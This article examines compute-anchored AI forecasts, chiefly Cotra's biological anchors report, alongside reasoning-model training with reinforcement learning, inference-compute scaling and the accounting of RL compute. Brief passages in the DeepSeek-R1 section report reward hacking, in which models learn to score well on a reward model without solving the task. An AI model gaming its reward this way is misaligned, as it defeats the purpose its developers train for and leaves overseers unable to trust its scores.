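# Reasoning models, inference compute and forecasts anchored to training compute

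## What does it mean to anchor a forecast to training compute?

To make a compute-anchored forecast of artificial intelligence, forecasters estimate how much computation developers would need to build a system of a given ability, then estimate when somebody could pay for it. The approach is appealing partly because computation can be measured. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. They use FLOP for the total amount of computation a machine did and FLOP per second for its speed. Because the totals are so large, forecasters write 1e15 for a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and call a factor of ten an order of magnitude.

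The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra wrote it as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how urgently to fund work on AI risks. The anchors are biological quantities, such as the computing power of the human brain, that serve as reference points for how much computation a machine would need. In 2020 the leading language model was GPT-3, and developers improved models mostly by training bigger ones on more text. Since late 2024 much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, from long computation while a model works on an answer, and from systems of many cooperating agents. Whether a forecast based on training compute still holds after this shift depends on which computation it includes.

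### A price and a date

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth about ten times faster, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of roughly every 25. This definition describes the software's effects but not what it looks like, which makes it hard to estimate what building it would require. Cotra therefore used a more concrete concept, a "transformative model", which is one trained model that would bring about the faster growth if people ran many copies of it throughout the economy.

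Anchoring a forecast to training compute means asking how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and in what year some project could afford that much.

Earlier forecasters mostly ignored the computation needed for training. In the 1990s, writers such as Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power of the brain, extrapolated the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI once a brain-equivalent computer became cheap, between 2010 and 2030. In the conversation with Filan, Cotra objected that a computer powerful enough to run a mind is no use without the program. In machine learning, training is how that program is found, and it takes far more computation than running the result for a while.

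Much less of the report is about affordability. Epoch AI, a research group that studies the field, lists the three trends behind Cotra's estimate of it. Every two to three years, better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, then levels off once it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The chance that a transformative model is affordable in a given year is then the chance that it requires less computation than the best-funded project could buy.

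### The formula

For most of the anchors, Cotra estimates the training requirement with one product:

**Train FLOP = F × H × K·P^α**

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, H is the number of seconds of experience in one data point, and K·P^α is the number of data points.

A second here means a subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a human would in one second. People read about three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to read three or four words. In an example from the report, quoted by Epoch AI, a model that runs on 1,000 times the computing power of a brain but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second performs about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person does. The unit lets Cotra compare brains with machines that process data much faster.

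The central value of F is about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. It starts from Joe Carlsmith's study of the brain for Open Philanthropy. The human brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires roughly once a second, and each firing does work comparable to between one and ten FLOP, which makes about 1e15 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Computation inside the neurons, the usual objection to this estimate, would change the total much only if each neuron did more than a thousand times the work of a synapse, because there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. Cotra then adjusted the figure for a machine. A transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which might lower the figure by one order of magnitude. But human-made devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts (her example is the camera and the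 eye), and she estimated that this raises it by a couple of orders of magnitude. The net adjustment is one order of magnitude upwards.

P is the number of parameters, the values in a neural network that training adjusts. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a model that keeps pace with human speech and reactions would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Cotra used these ranges to estimate P at about 3e14, a little below the number of synapses in the brain.

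K and α describe how the amount of data a model needs grows with its size. Cotra fitted them to the record of existing systems and to theory, and put α at around 0.8. At that value, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data points.

The remaining term, H, is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped. A language model that predicts the next word has a short horizon because it gets feedback immediately after each prediction. A model that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft and gets feedback only at the end has a horizon closer to ten minutes, and for an animal under natural selection the horizon is a generation. The horizon can be much shorter than the task, though. A customer-service call lasts several minutes, but a model can learn most of what makes a good reply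 from the reply itself.

Cotra works through the example of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She supposes a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with F at 1e11 and P at 3e9, and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion data points. Multiplying F, the horizon and the number of data points gives roughly 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. (The printed calculation shows 1e11 in place of the parameter count, but its total matches 3e9.) Nobody had built such a model, which did not surprise Cotra given the price of training one to play video games.

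Cotra derives P from F, so an error in F enters the product twice, and changing F by one order of magnitude changes the training requirement by almost two. She told Filan that the brain estimate was the most important number to get right, but her largest uncertainty was about H. She considered values from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and using a year instead of a second raises the training requirement by more than seven orders of magnitude.

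### Six anchors

Cotra divided the range of horizons into three bands and added three more hypotheses with different biological reference points. She weighted each of the six by her probability that it best describes the minimum computation required with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What fixes the training requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32 | 1e27 before adjustment, 1e28 after | 5% |
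| Short horizon | Network on the scale of the brain, 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds per data point | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Same F, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and 1 to 32 subjective years per data point | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Network on the scale of the brain, 1,000 to 1 million subjective seconds per data point | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Network on the scale of the brain, 1 million to 1 billion subjective seconds per data point | 1e38 | 15% |
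| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Every input is a probability distribution, so multiplying the central values of F, H and the rest will not reproduce the medians.

The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the formula. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP per second performs 1e24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra raised this figure to 1e27, partly because machines learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of a hundred human lifetimes of text and was still far less useful than a person in almost any job. Cotra then raised the figure to 1e28 by considering what companies could already afford to train. AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system from 2019, took about 1e23 FLOP to train and cost around $1 million.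 If so little computation were enough for a transformative model, some company would surely have built one, so Cotra ruled out everything below 1e23 and discounted values between 1e23 and 1e27.

The evolution figure is cruder. She assumed that about 1e21 creatures were alive at any moment over the roughly 1e16 seconds since neurons appeared, and that the average ancestor was no more capable than a nematode worm, at 10,000 FLOP per second. This gives a total of 1e25 FLOP per second across all creatures. She spent the least time on this hypothesis and suspected that researchers could do considerably better than evolution.

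Cotra called the long-horizon anchor her "naive" default. She reasoned that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that ordinary training algorithms are far less efficient. Training might therefore have to produce a model that is a good learner, as natural selection did for animals with feedback only once per generation. She still gave more weight to the medium-horizon anchor because she expected researchers to find ways to shorten the horizon.

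The weights are the most subjective part of the forecast and drew most of the criticism. Cotra told Filan that weighting all six anchors equally gave a similar median date but a quite different probability of transformative AI within the next five or ten years. That is a weakness because she and Open Philanthropy cared most about the chance that it would come soon.

### Four assumptions

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Cotra's own recipe for an automated customer-service agent follows this sequence, starting with text from the internet, then using transcripts of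 real calls, and finishing with reinforcement learning from human ratings. But her framework treats training as one run. The formula has a single F, a single H and a single count of data points, and the affordability calculation prices all the training as one purchase.

It also treats that training run as fixing what the model can do. Inference compute, the FLOP used to run the finished model on a task, enters only through F, the rate at which the model runs. There is no term for how much better the same model's answer to a hard problem might be if it worked ten or a thousand times longer. In 2020 this omission mattered little, because language models had few good ways to use the extra time.

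The forecast also assumes that the transformative system is one model. Cotra argues for long horizons by asking what it would take "for a single model to have a transformative impact on its own". Today a working system usually also includes a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts, or coordinates several copies or different models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra thought many interacting systems were a more plausible route to transformation than one model acting alone, much as many technologies together made the Industrial Revolution, but she used a single training run because she could quantify it.

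The last assumption, which follows from the formula, is that running the model takes little computation compared with training it. Dividing the training total by F gives H × K·P^α, the number of subjective seconds of experience that training consumes. The same amount of computation could run finished copies for the same vast number of subjective seconds. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* uses the report's estimates for a human-level system in about 2036 to calculate that the computing power that trained the system could run several hundred million copies for a year each. Cotra could thus use the date at which training becomes affordable as a proxy for the date of the economic effects, without budgeting separately for running the model.

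### Bounds on a date

On its central settings, the model gave a 50% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by about 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, summarised the output in *Forecasting transformative AI* as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. He did not read these figures as a prediction of the most likely year, and in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he concedes most of what critics had said. The report "acts as if" developers will reach transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on very long tasks, and he thinks they almost certainly will not. He expects a mixture of narrower systems to gradually take over scientific work, with no "master run". He contrasts the method with climate models, which try to include every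 major influence on future temperature, whereas Cotra leaves out obvious influences such as the difficulty of setting up training tasks.

In Karnofsky's view, the anchors can limit the range of reasonable opinion. On Cotra's projections, by 2060 someone could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, with models ten times the size of the brain and tasks that take immense computation to attempt even once. By 2100 someone could afford to repeat the computation of evolution. Karnofsky therefore put the chance of transformative AI at about one half by 2060 and two thirds by 2100, and had trouble understanding anyone who went below a quarter for 2060 or a third for 2100. For 2036 he said at least 10%, and had little sympathy for anything above 50%.

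These limits are not equally strong. If brute force becomes affordable in a certain year, a cheaper method can only bring the date forward, which is why Epoch AI describes the single-run route as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival time. The bound is soft because a shortage of suitable data or training environments could delay arrival even with enough compute. The argument provides no comparable lower bound, since the cost of brute force is little guide to how soon someone might find a cheaper method. The anchors therefore gave much less support to Karnofsky's 50% ceiling for 2036 than to his floors for 2060 and 2100. The ceiling has also aged worse. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* described a debate over dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with Cotra's original median no longer plausible. It attributed most of the gap between her median and those dates to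 her low estimate of algorithmic progress.

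## How are reasoning models trained and run?

In Cotra's framework, a model goes through one training run and then works at a fixed rate. Developers of reasoning models add a second kind of training, and users choose how long a model works on each problem. A reasoning model is a language model that, before it answers, writes a long chain of thought, which is intermediate text in which it works towards a solution. Developers mostly teach this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

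### From attempts to an update

Training starts from a pretrained model, which can already produce plausible solutions to many problems. For each training problem, the model generates a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts that include both the reasoning and the final answer. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A checker then scores them. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a reference answer, and in programming it runs the code against tests. For qualities that can't be checked this way, such as the helpfulness of a reply, developers use a reward model, a separate network that predicts which replies people would prefer. The training algorithm then updates the model's parameters to make the tokens of the better rollouts more likely and those of the worse rollouts less likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

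The dominant algorithm for this, according to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each rollout only with the others on the same problem:

**A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)**

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards, and A_i is the "advantage", which sets the direction and strength of the update.

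Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and two are right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. Every token in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage, so training makes a false start in a successful attempt more likely too. If only one of the eight attempts were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the comparison provides no training signal, so the useful problems are those the model solves some of the time.

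The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation. It also avoids having to make this prediction, which is especially hard for long chains of thought because the model may later abandon what it wrote at the start.

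### DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented early use of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though OpenAI's o1 came earlier. DeepSeek started from a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

In their first experiment, R1-Zero, they applied reinforcement learning to this model without first showing it worked solutions. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct result and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. The researchers avoided reward models for these tasks because, in large-scale training, a model tends to find ways to score well on a reward model without solving the problem, which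 is known as reward hacking.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The chains of thought grew longer throughout training, although training did not reward length, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. Both length and accuracy jumped when the researchers doubled the token limit per rollout from 32,768 to 65,536.

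R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To build R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples. It combined these with 200,000 non-reasoning samples for another round of fine-tuning, then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning. It used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

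The extra stages brought little improvement in competition mathematics, where R1 scored 79.8% on AIME. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The larger gains were in programming and conversation. R1's rating on the programming site Codeforces was 2,029, against 1,444 for R1-Zero, and it scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well replies please a judge, against 24.7% for R1-Zero.

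The need to check answers affected which tasks DeepSeek used to train R1. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct, and did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

### Training recipes in 2026

Newer recipes cover much of what R1's left out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short fine-tuning phase that sets the format of answers and tool calls, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. The tasks include mathematics and competitive programming, as R1's did, along with software engineering, work in a computer terminal, web search and professional office work.

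Several developers now train specialists and then combine them. For its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek trains a separate expert for each domain with fine-tuning and GRPO. It then merges them by on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes its own answers and learns from how the experts would have continued them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same final step with twelve teachers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes averaging the experts' parameters instead. Its developers chose specialists partly because each takes less computation, and because different teams could train them on different clusters without having to stabilise one run across all domains. The formula in the biological anchors report treats training as one run, but these recipes use several parallel runs and then merge the results.

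### Ways of spending inference compute

A model performs about two FLOP per active parameter for each token it generates, plus an amount for attention that grows with the length of the text (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*). Generating a 32,768-token chain of thought with R1 therefore takes at least 2.4e15 FLOP. Developers can use more compute on a problem by lengthening one attempt, making several attempts, or combining the two.

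| Method | Where the computation goes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Longer chain of thought | More tokens in one attempt | A prompt is enough for short chains; long, productive ones usually come from reinforcement learning or from training on another model's reasoning |
| Voting | Independent attempts, of which the most common answer wins | No special training, but answers that can be compared |
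| Best-of-N selection | Independent attempts, of which one is chosen | No special training of the model, but a checker or a scoring model |
| Tree search | Several partial solutions, with more work on the promising ones | A way to score unfinished work |
| Tools and agents | Searches, program runs and reasoning about their results, sometimes for hours | A scaffold, and in current recipes reinforcement learning on tasks with tools |

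Search is much older than language models. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions a second, and DeepMind's AlphaGo examined far fewer because one trained network proposed moves and another judged positions. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues say search came late to language models partly because early models were weak and gained more from better training than from extra attempts, and partly because users expected an immediate reply.

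Training affects how much a model gains from extra computation. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues tested nine models on eight kinds of reasoning task in *Eureka Inference-Time Scaling Insights*. On the hardest route-planning problems, they let OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and GPT-4o, a conventional one, try again after feedback on each wrong answer, and o1 improved much faster. They also ran every model five times and used the known answers to pick a correct attempt whenever there was one. All the models, including the conventional ones, did better this way than on an average attempt, so a good way to select among attempts would improve their results.

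Using more tokens does not reliably improve a model's answers. Balachandran and colleagues found that a model's longer answers were on average less accurate than its shorter ones. This is weak evidence against long reasoning, because models like R1 write more when a problem is harder. Comparing the same model on the same tasks at different effort settings is more informative. On a difficult set of programming tasks, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from roughly 11.5% at the lowest reasoning effort to 30.9% at the highest, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the model's system card. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed between 5% and 6% at every setting. Yet on Vending-Bench, a simulated business that the model runs over a long period, Fable 5 did best at "high" effort rather than "max", according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's documentation explains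 that developers can change Fable 5.1's effort from one message to the next, so no single figure describes how much computation the model uses, even within one conversation.

### New abilities, or easier access to old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more likely to use those it already has. The answer affects any forecast anchored to training compute. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities created in pretraining, pretraining compute still limits what the model can do. The training requirement should also include the compute used for reinforcement learning, as a separate source of capability, if reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

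*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case that reinforcement learning creates no new reasoning ability. It compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

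The trained models solved far more problems than the base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, 450 steps of training raised pass@1 on unseen competition problems from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but also loses some of them. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

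One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if the answer was correct and another model judged the reasoning correct too. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, it showed no improvement. Lucky guesses cannot fully explain the crossover, though, because Yue and colleagues also saw it in programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests. They also read the base model's successful attempts at its hardest problems by hand, and found at least one sound chain of thought for most of those problems.

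Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what it means. If one rollout in eight succeeds, the model's chance of solving the problem is around 1/8, so its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about (7/8)^256, or 1e-15. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it does make the model's answers less varied, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. These losses could therefore hide smaller but real gains. The team tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during ordinary training.

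They then concentrated the training on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, which provide no training signal under standard GRPO. Pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 53.3% for the base model, 63.3% after this training and 46.7% after standard GRPO. The gain over the base model amounts to three of the exam's 30 problems, and the improvement on three other benchmarks was at most 0.4 points. The experiment is better evidence that the losses can be avoided than that the training produces large new abilities.

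Part of the disagreement is about whether a solution counts as new if the base model could already do each step but would almost never complete them all. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 100-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will succeed more than a third of the time.

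Controlled experiments mostly fit this account. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught models to reason forwards, backwards or both ways on artificial problems before applying reinforcement learning. Models taught both strategies learned which one suited each problem, while those taught only one carried it over to longer problems and then levelled off at 50% to 60%. They did not learn the other strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports accuracy near zero in most settings where a problem required a new kind of solution.

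Combining familiar skills works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second depends on the answer to the first, and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% when trained on the problems individually. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) also found that models trained on an arithmetic puzzle could solve larger puzzles whose solutions had shapes that did not appear in training.

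Looking inside the models has not settled whether reinforcement learning improves their underlying reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed what a model wrote but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and clearly present by the end. The length of training may also matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a small base model could already solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 school-level problems that reinforcement learning had appeared to teach it to solve. Longer training modestly improved the reasoning itself.

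The loss of rare solutions matters in practice whichever side is right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts and search help most on problems that a model solves only occasionally. Training that removes those occasional successes improves the model's first answer but reduces what it can gain from extra inference compute.

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than DeepSeek's and from short problems with a single final answer. DeepSeek's researchers lean towards elicitation, crediting the pretrained model with much of the potential for reasoning. They also note that the web pages it learned from included many answers written by OpenAI's models. But Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of early 2025, and suggested that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce abilities the base model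 lacks. Developers have since moved in that direction by using reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve tools.

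## Which computation counts as training once reinforcement learning is included?

Cotra's formula covers a single training run. The developer of a reasoning model also uses compute for rollouts, for the software and models that grade them, for specialist models that it later merges, and for unpublished experiments. "Training compute" can mean any part of this, so two people can correctly quote very different totals for the same model.

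The useful total depends on the question. To compare finished models, it may be enough to count the computation that changed their parameters. A forecaster who wants to know when a transformative model will become affordable has to count all the computation the first project to build one would have to pay for. The table applies this test to eight kinds of computation. P is the number of parameters active for each token.

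| Computation | Approximate size | Include in the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6P FLOP per token | Yes |
| Generating rollouts | 2P per token | Yes, even for rollouts that developers discard |
| Parameter updates | 6P per token of the rollouts kept | Yes |
| Grading | Almost nothing for a fixed rule; for a model, 2 × its active parameters per token it reads | Yes |
| Running environments | No general formula | Yes, in money rather than FLOP |
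| Synthetic data from earlier models | 2 × the earlier model's active parameters per token | Yes, unless the data are already public |
| Distillation from a larger teacher | The teacher's training, plus the cost of running it | Yes, unless a suitable teacher already exists |
| Experiments that never ship | Several times the final run, in spending | In the project's budget, but not in the training requirement |

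### From tokens to FLOP

A model with P active parameters takes about 2P FLOP to process a token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training on that token also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about 4P FLOP more. Pretraining on D tokens therefore takes about 6PD FLOP.

In reinforcement learning, the model first writes the text it will learn from, called a rollout. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts 2P FLOPs per token for this, where P is the number of parameters, and another 2P if a reference copy of the model also processes the rollout. Updating the parameters then takes about 6P for each token that developers keep, as in pretraining. These figures leave out attention, so they are too low for very long rollouts.

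Suppose developers generate T tokens of rollouts, keep a fraction k of them for updates, and use no reference copy. Reinforcement learning then takes (2 + 6k)PT FLOP, and it matches pretraining when

**T / D = 6 / (2 + 6k)**

If developers keep every rollout for training, reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining once the model has generated three quarters as many tokens as it was pretrained on. If they keep half, the model has to generate 1.2 times as many. These ratios don't depend on the model's size.

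A hypothetical model has 100 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 1.2e25 FLOP. Its rollouts average 20,000 tokens, and its developers discard the half that provide no training signal. Each rollout generated takes 1e16 FLOP on average, including its share of the updates.

| Rollouts | Tokens generated | Reinforcement learning FLOP | Relative to pretraining |
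|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 trillion | 1e23 | 0.8% |
| 100 million | 2 trillion | 1e24 | 8% |
| 1.2 billion | 24 trillion | 1.2e25 | 100% |
| 12 billion | 240 trillion | 1.2e26 | 1,000% |

A model reaches parity after fewer rollouts if each one is longer. Cursor, which trains its own models for its coding tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The hypothetical model would reach parity after 120 million rollouts of 200,000 tokens each.

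By the same arithmetic, early reinforcement learning runs used little compute relative to pretraining. Pretraining the base model for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about 3.3e24 FLOP. If all 5.3 million rollouts had reached the later limit of 65,536 tokens, generating them, updating the model and running the reference copy would together have taken 1.3e23 FLOP, or 4% of pretraining. If they had averaged 10,000 tokens, the share would have been 0.6%.

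### Why equal FLOP can have unequal prices

A pretraining text already exists, so the hardware can process all its tokens at once, and each parameter it fetches from memory serves thousands of tokens. In a rollout, the model generates one token at a time, so the hardware has to fetch the active parameters again for every new token, and its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Developers generate many rollouts in parallel to share each fetch, but each rollout needs its own memory, which limits how many fit. Some rollouts also finish long before others, and an agent has to pause while a program runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, adds that if developers update the parameters during a rollout, the model has to reprocess the text so far before it can continue.

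In the Epoch AI analysis *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5% to 20%. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%. With the chip speed they assume and a price of $2 an hour, 1e24 FLOP of pretraining costs about $2.5 million at the middle of the range. The same amount of reinforcement learning costs $5.6 million on the main text's figures and $18 million on the appendix's. The hypothetical model's reinforcement learning would therefore start to cost more than its pretraining at between 170 million and 520 million rollouts, well before it used more FLOP.

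Xiaomi's own accounts support the same conclusion. For the larger of its two models, generating rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost of reinforcement learning, updates for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. If the company trained once on every token, the updates needed three times as many FLOP as generation, so a FLOP of generation cost about three times as much as a FLOP of updating. The difference would be smaller if the company discarded many rollouts.

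Cotra's single price per FLOP was reasonable when nearly all the computation was of one kind. A forecaster who includes reinforcement learning should price each stage separately before adding up the costs, because a single price would understate the total.

### How large is the reinforcement learning share?

Leading developers rarely publish their totals, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, relative to their base models. He suggests 10% for OpenAI's o3, which used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, but he offers this figure to illustrate a tenfold increase from 1%, not as a measurement. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) criticises other parts of Ord's argument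 but agrees that reinforcement learning was a small fraction of the training cost of both o1 and o3.

The evidence for a much larger share comes from xAI, whose July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 included a chart on which reinforcement learning appeared to use about as much compute as pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point but not quite there. A launch chart is thin evidence. If its bars showed processor time rather than FLOP, reinforcement learning would have used only 14% to 44% as many FLOP as pretraining, based on the efficiency figures above.

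Parity between reinforcement learning and pretraining compute matters because further growth in reinforcement learning then adds much more to the total. A developer whose reinforcement learning adds 1% to total training compute can multiply it by ten and use only 9% more compute overall. At parity, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

The highest figure from 2026 comes from Cursor, which built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor says additional training and reinforcement learning made up 85% of the model's compute, nearly six times the base model's share. Some of that 85% was continued pretraining. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a phase of continued pretraining before the reinforcement learning, and Composer 2.5 also went through continued pretraining. Cursor specialises in programming and got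 its base model from another company, so its split is a poor guide to how a developer of general models divides its compute.

Xiaomi's figures suggest a lower share for reinforcement learning. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. At the prices above, $2.6 million would pay for about 1e24 FLOP of pretraining, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for R1's base model. Unless Xiaomi pretrained on a much smaller scale than DeepSeek, reinforcement learning was the smaller part of its training cost.

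Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also need not keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied how best to divide a fixed budget, and for a model of 20 million parameters the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found that the best share rises at first and then falls, with pretraining always taking the largest share. Neither result comes from anything near the size of a leading model, but together they are a reason not to extrapolate from 1%, 10% and parity to a future in which pretraining makes up very little of training compute.

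Even if reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, including it would be a modest correction to Cotra's forecast. Doubling the compute adds 0.3 orders of magnitude, while the medians of her anchors range from 1e28 to 1e41. The correction matters much more for extrapolating the compute of recent models, because a series that counts only pretraining will show a slowdown when developers are shifting compute to reinforcement learning.

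### Graders and environments

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the computation of reinforcement learning into generating rollouts, updating the model and evaluating rewards. Wilhelm and Kao trained small models on mathematics with several kinds of reward. Checking an answer against a rule took almost no computation. When a 7-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning of a 3-billion-parameter model, the grader needed more than twice as much computation to process a token as the smaller model needed to generate it. In the runs with the highest training reward, updates took about 72% of the computation budget with rule-based rewards and about 44% with the grading model, because grading took part of the budget. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers report all three amounts alongside the total.

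Grading could take a larger share of the compute as developers train models on work that no simple rule can check. If the project has to build a grader, the forecast should also include the compute used to train it, though the project can divide that compute among the many runs that use the grader.

The computation used to run environments is harder to count. Cotra's 2020 report explicitly assumes that running the model will take far more computation than running its environment, and its formula has no term for the environment. This is clearly right for text, images and video, where the environment is a stored file. Cotra was less sure about simulated worlds. She noted that video-game engines used roughly as much computation as the agents playing them, but she expected the agents to grow faster than the games. An environment that used as much computation as the agent would only double the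 total.

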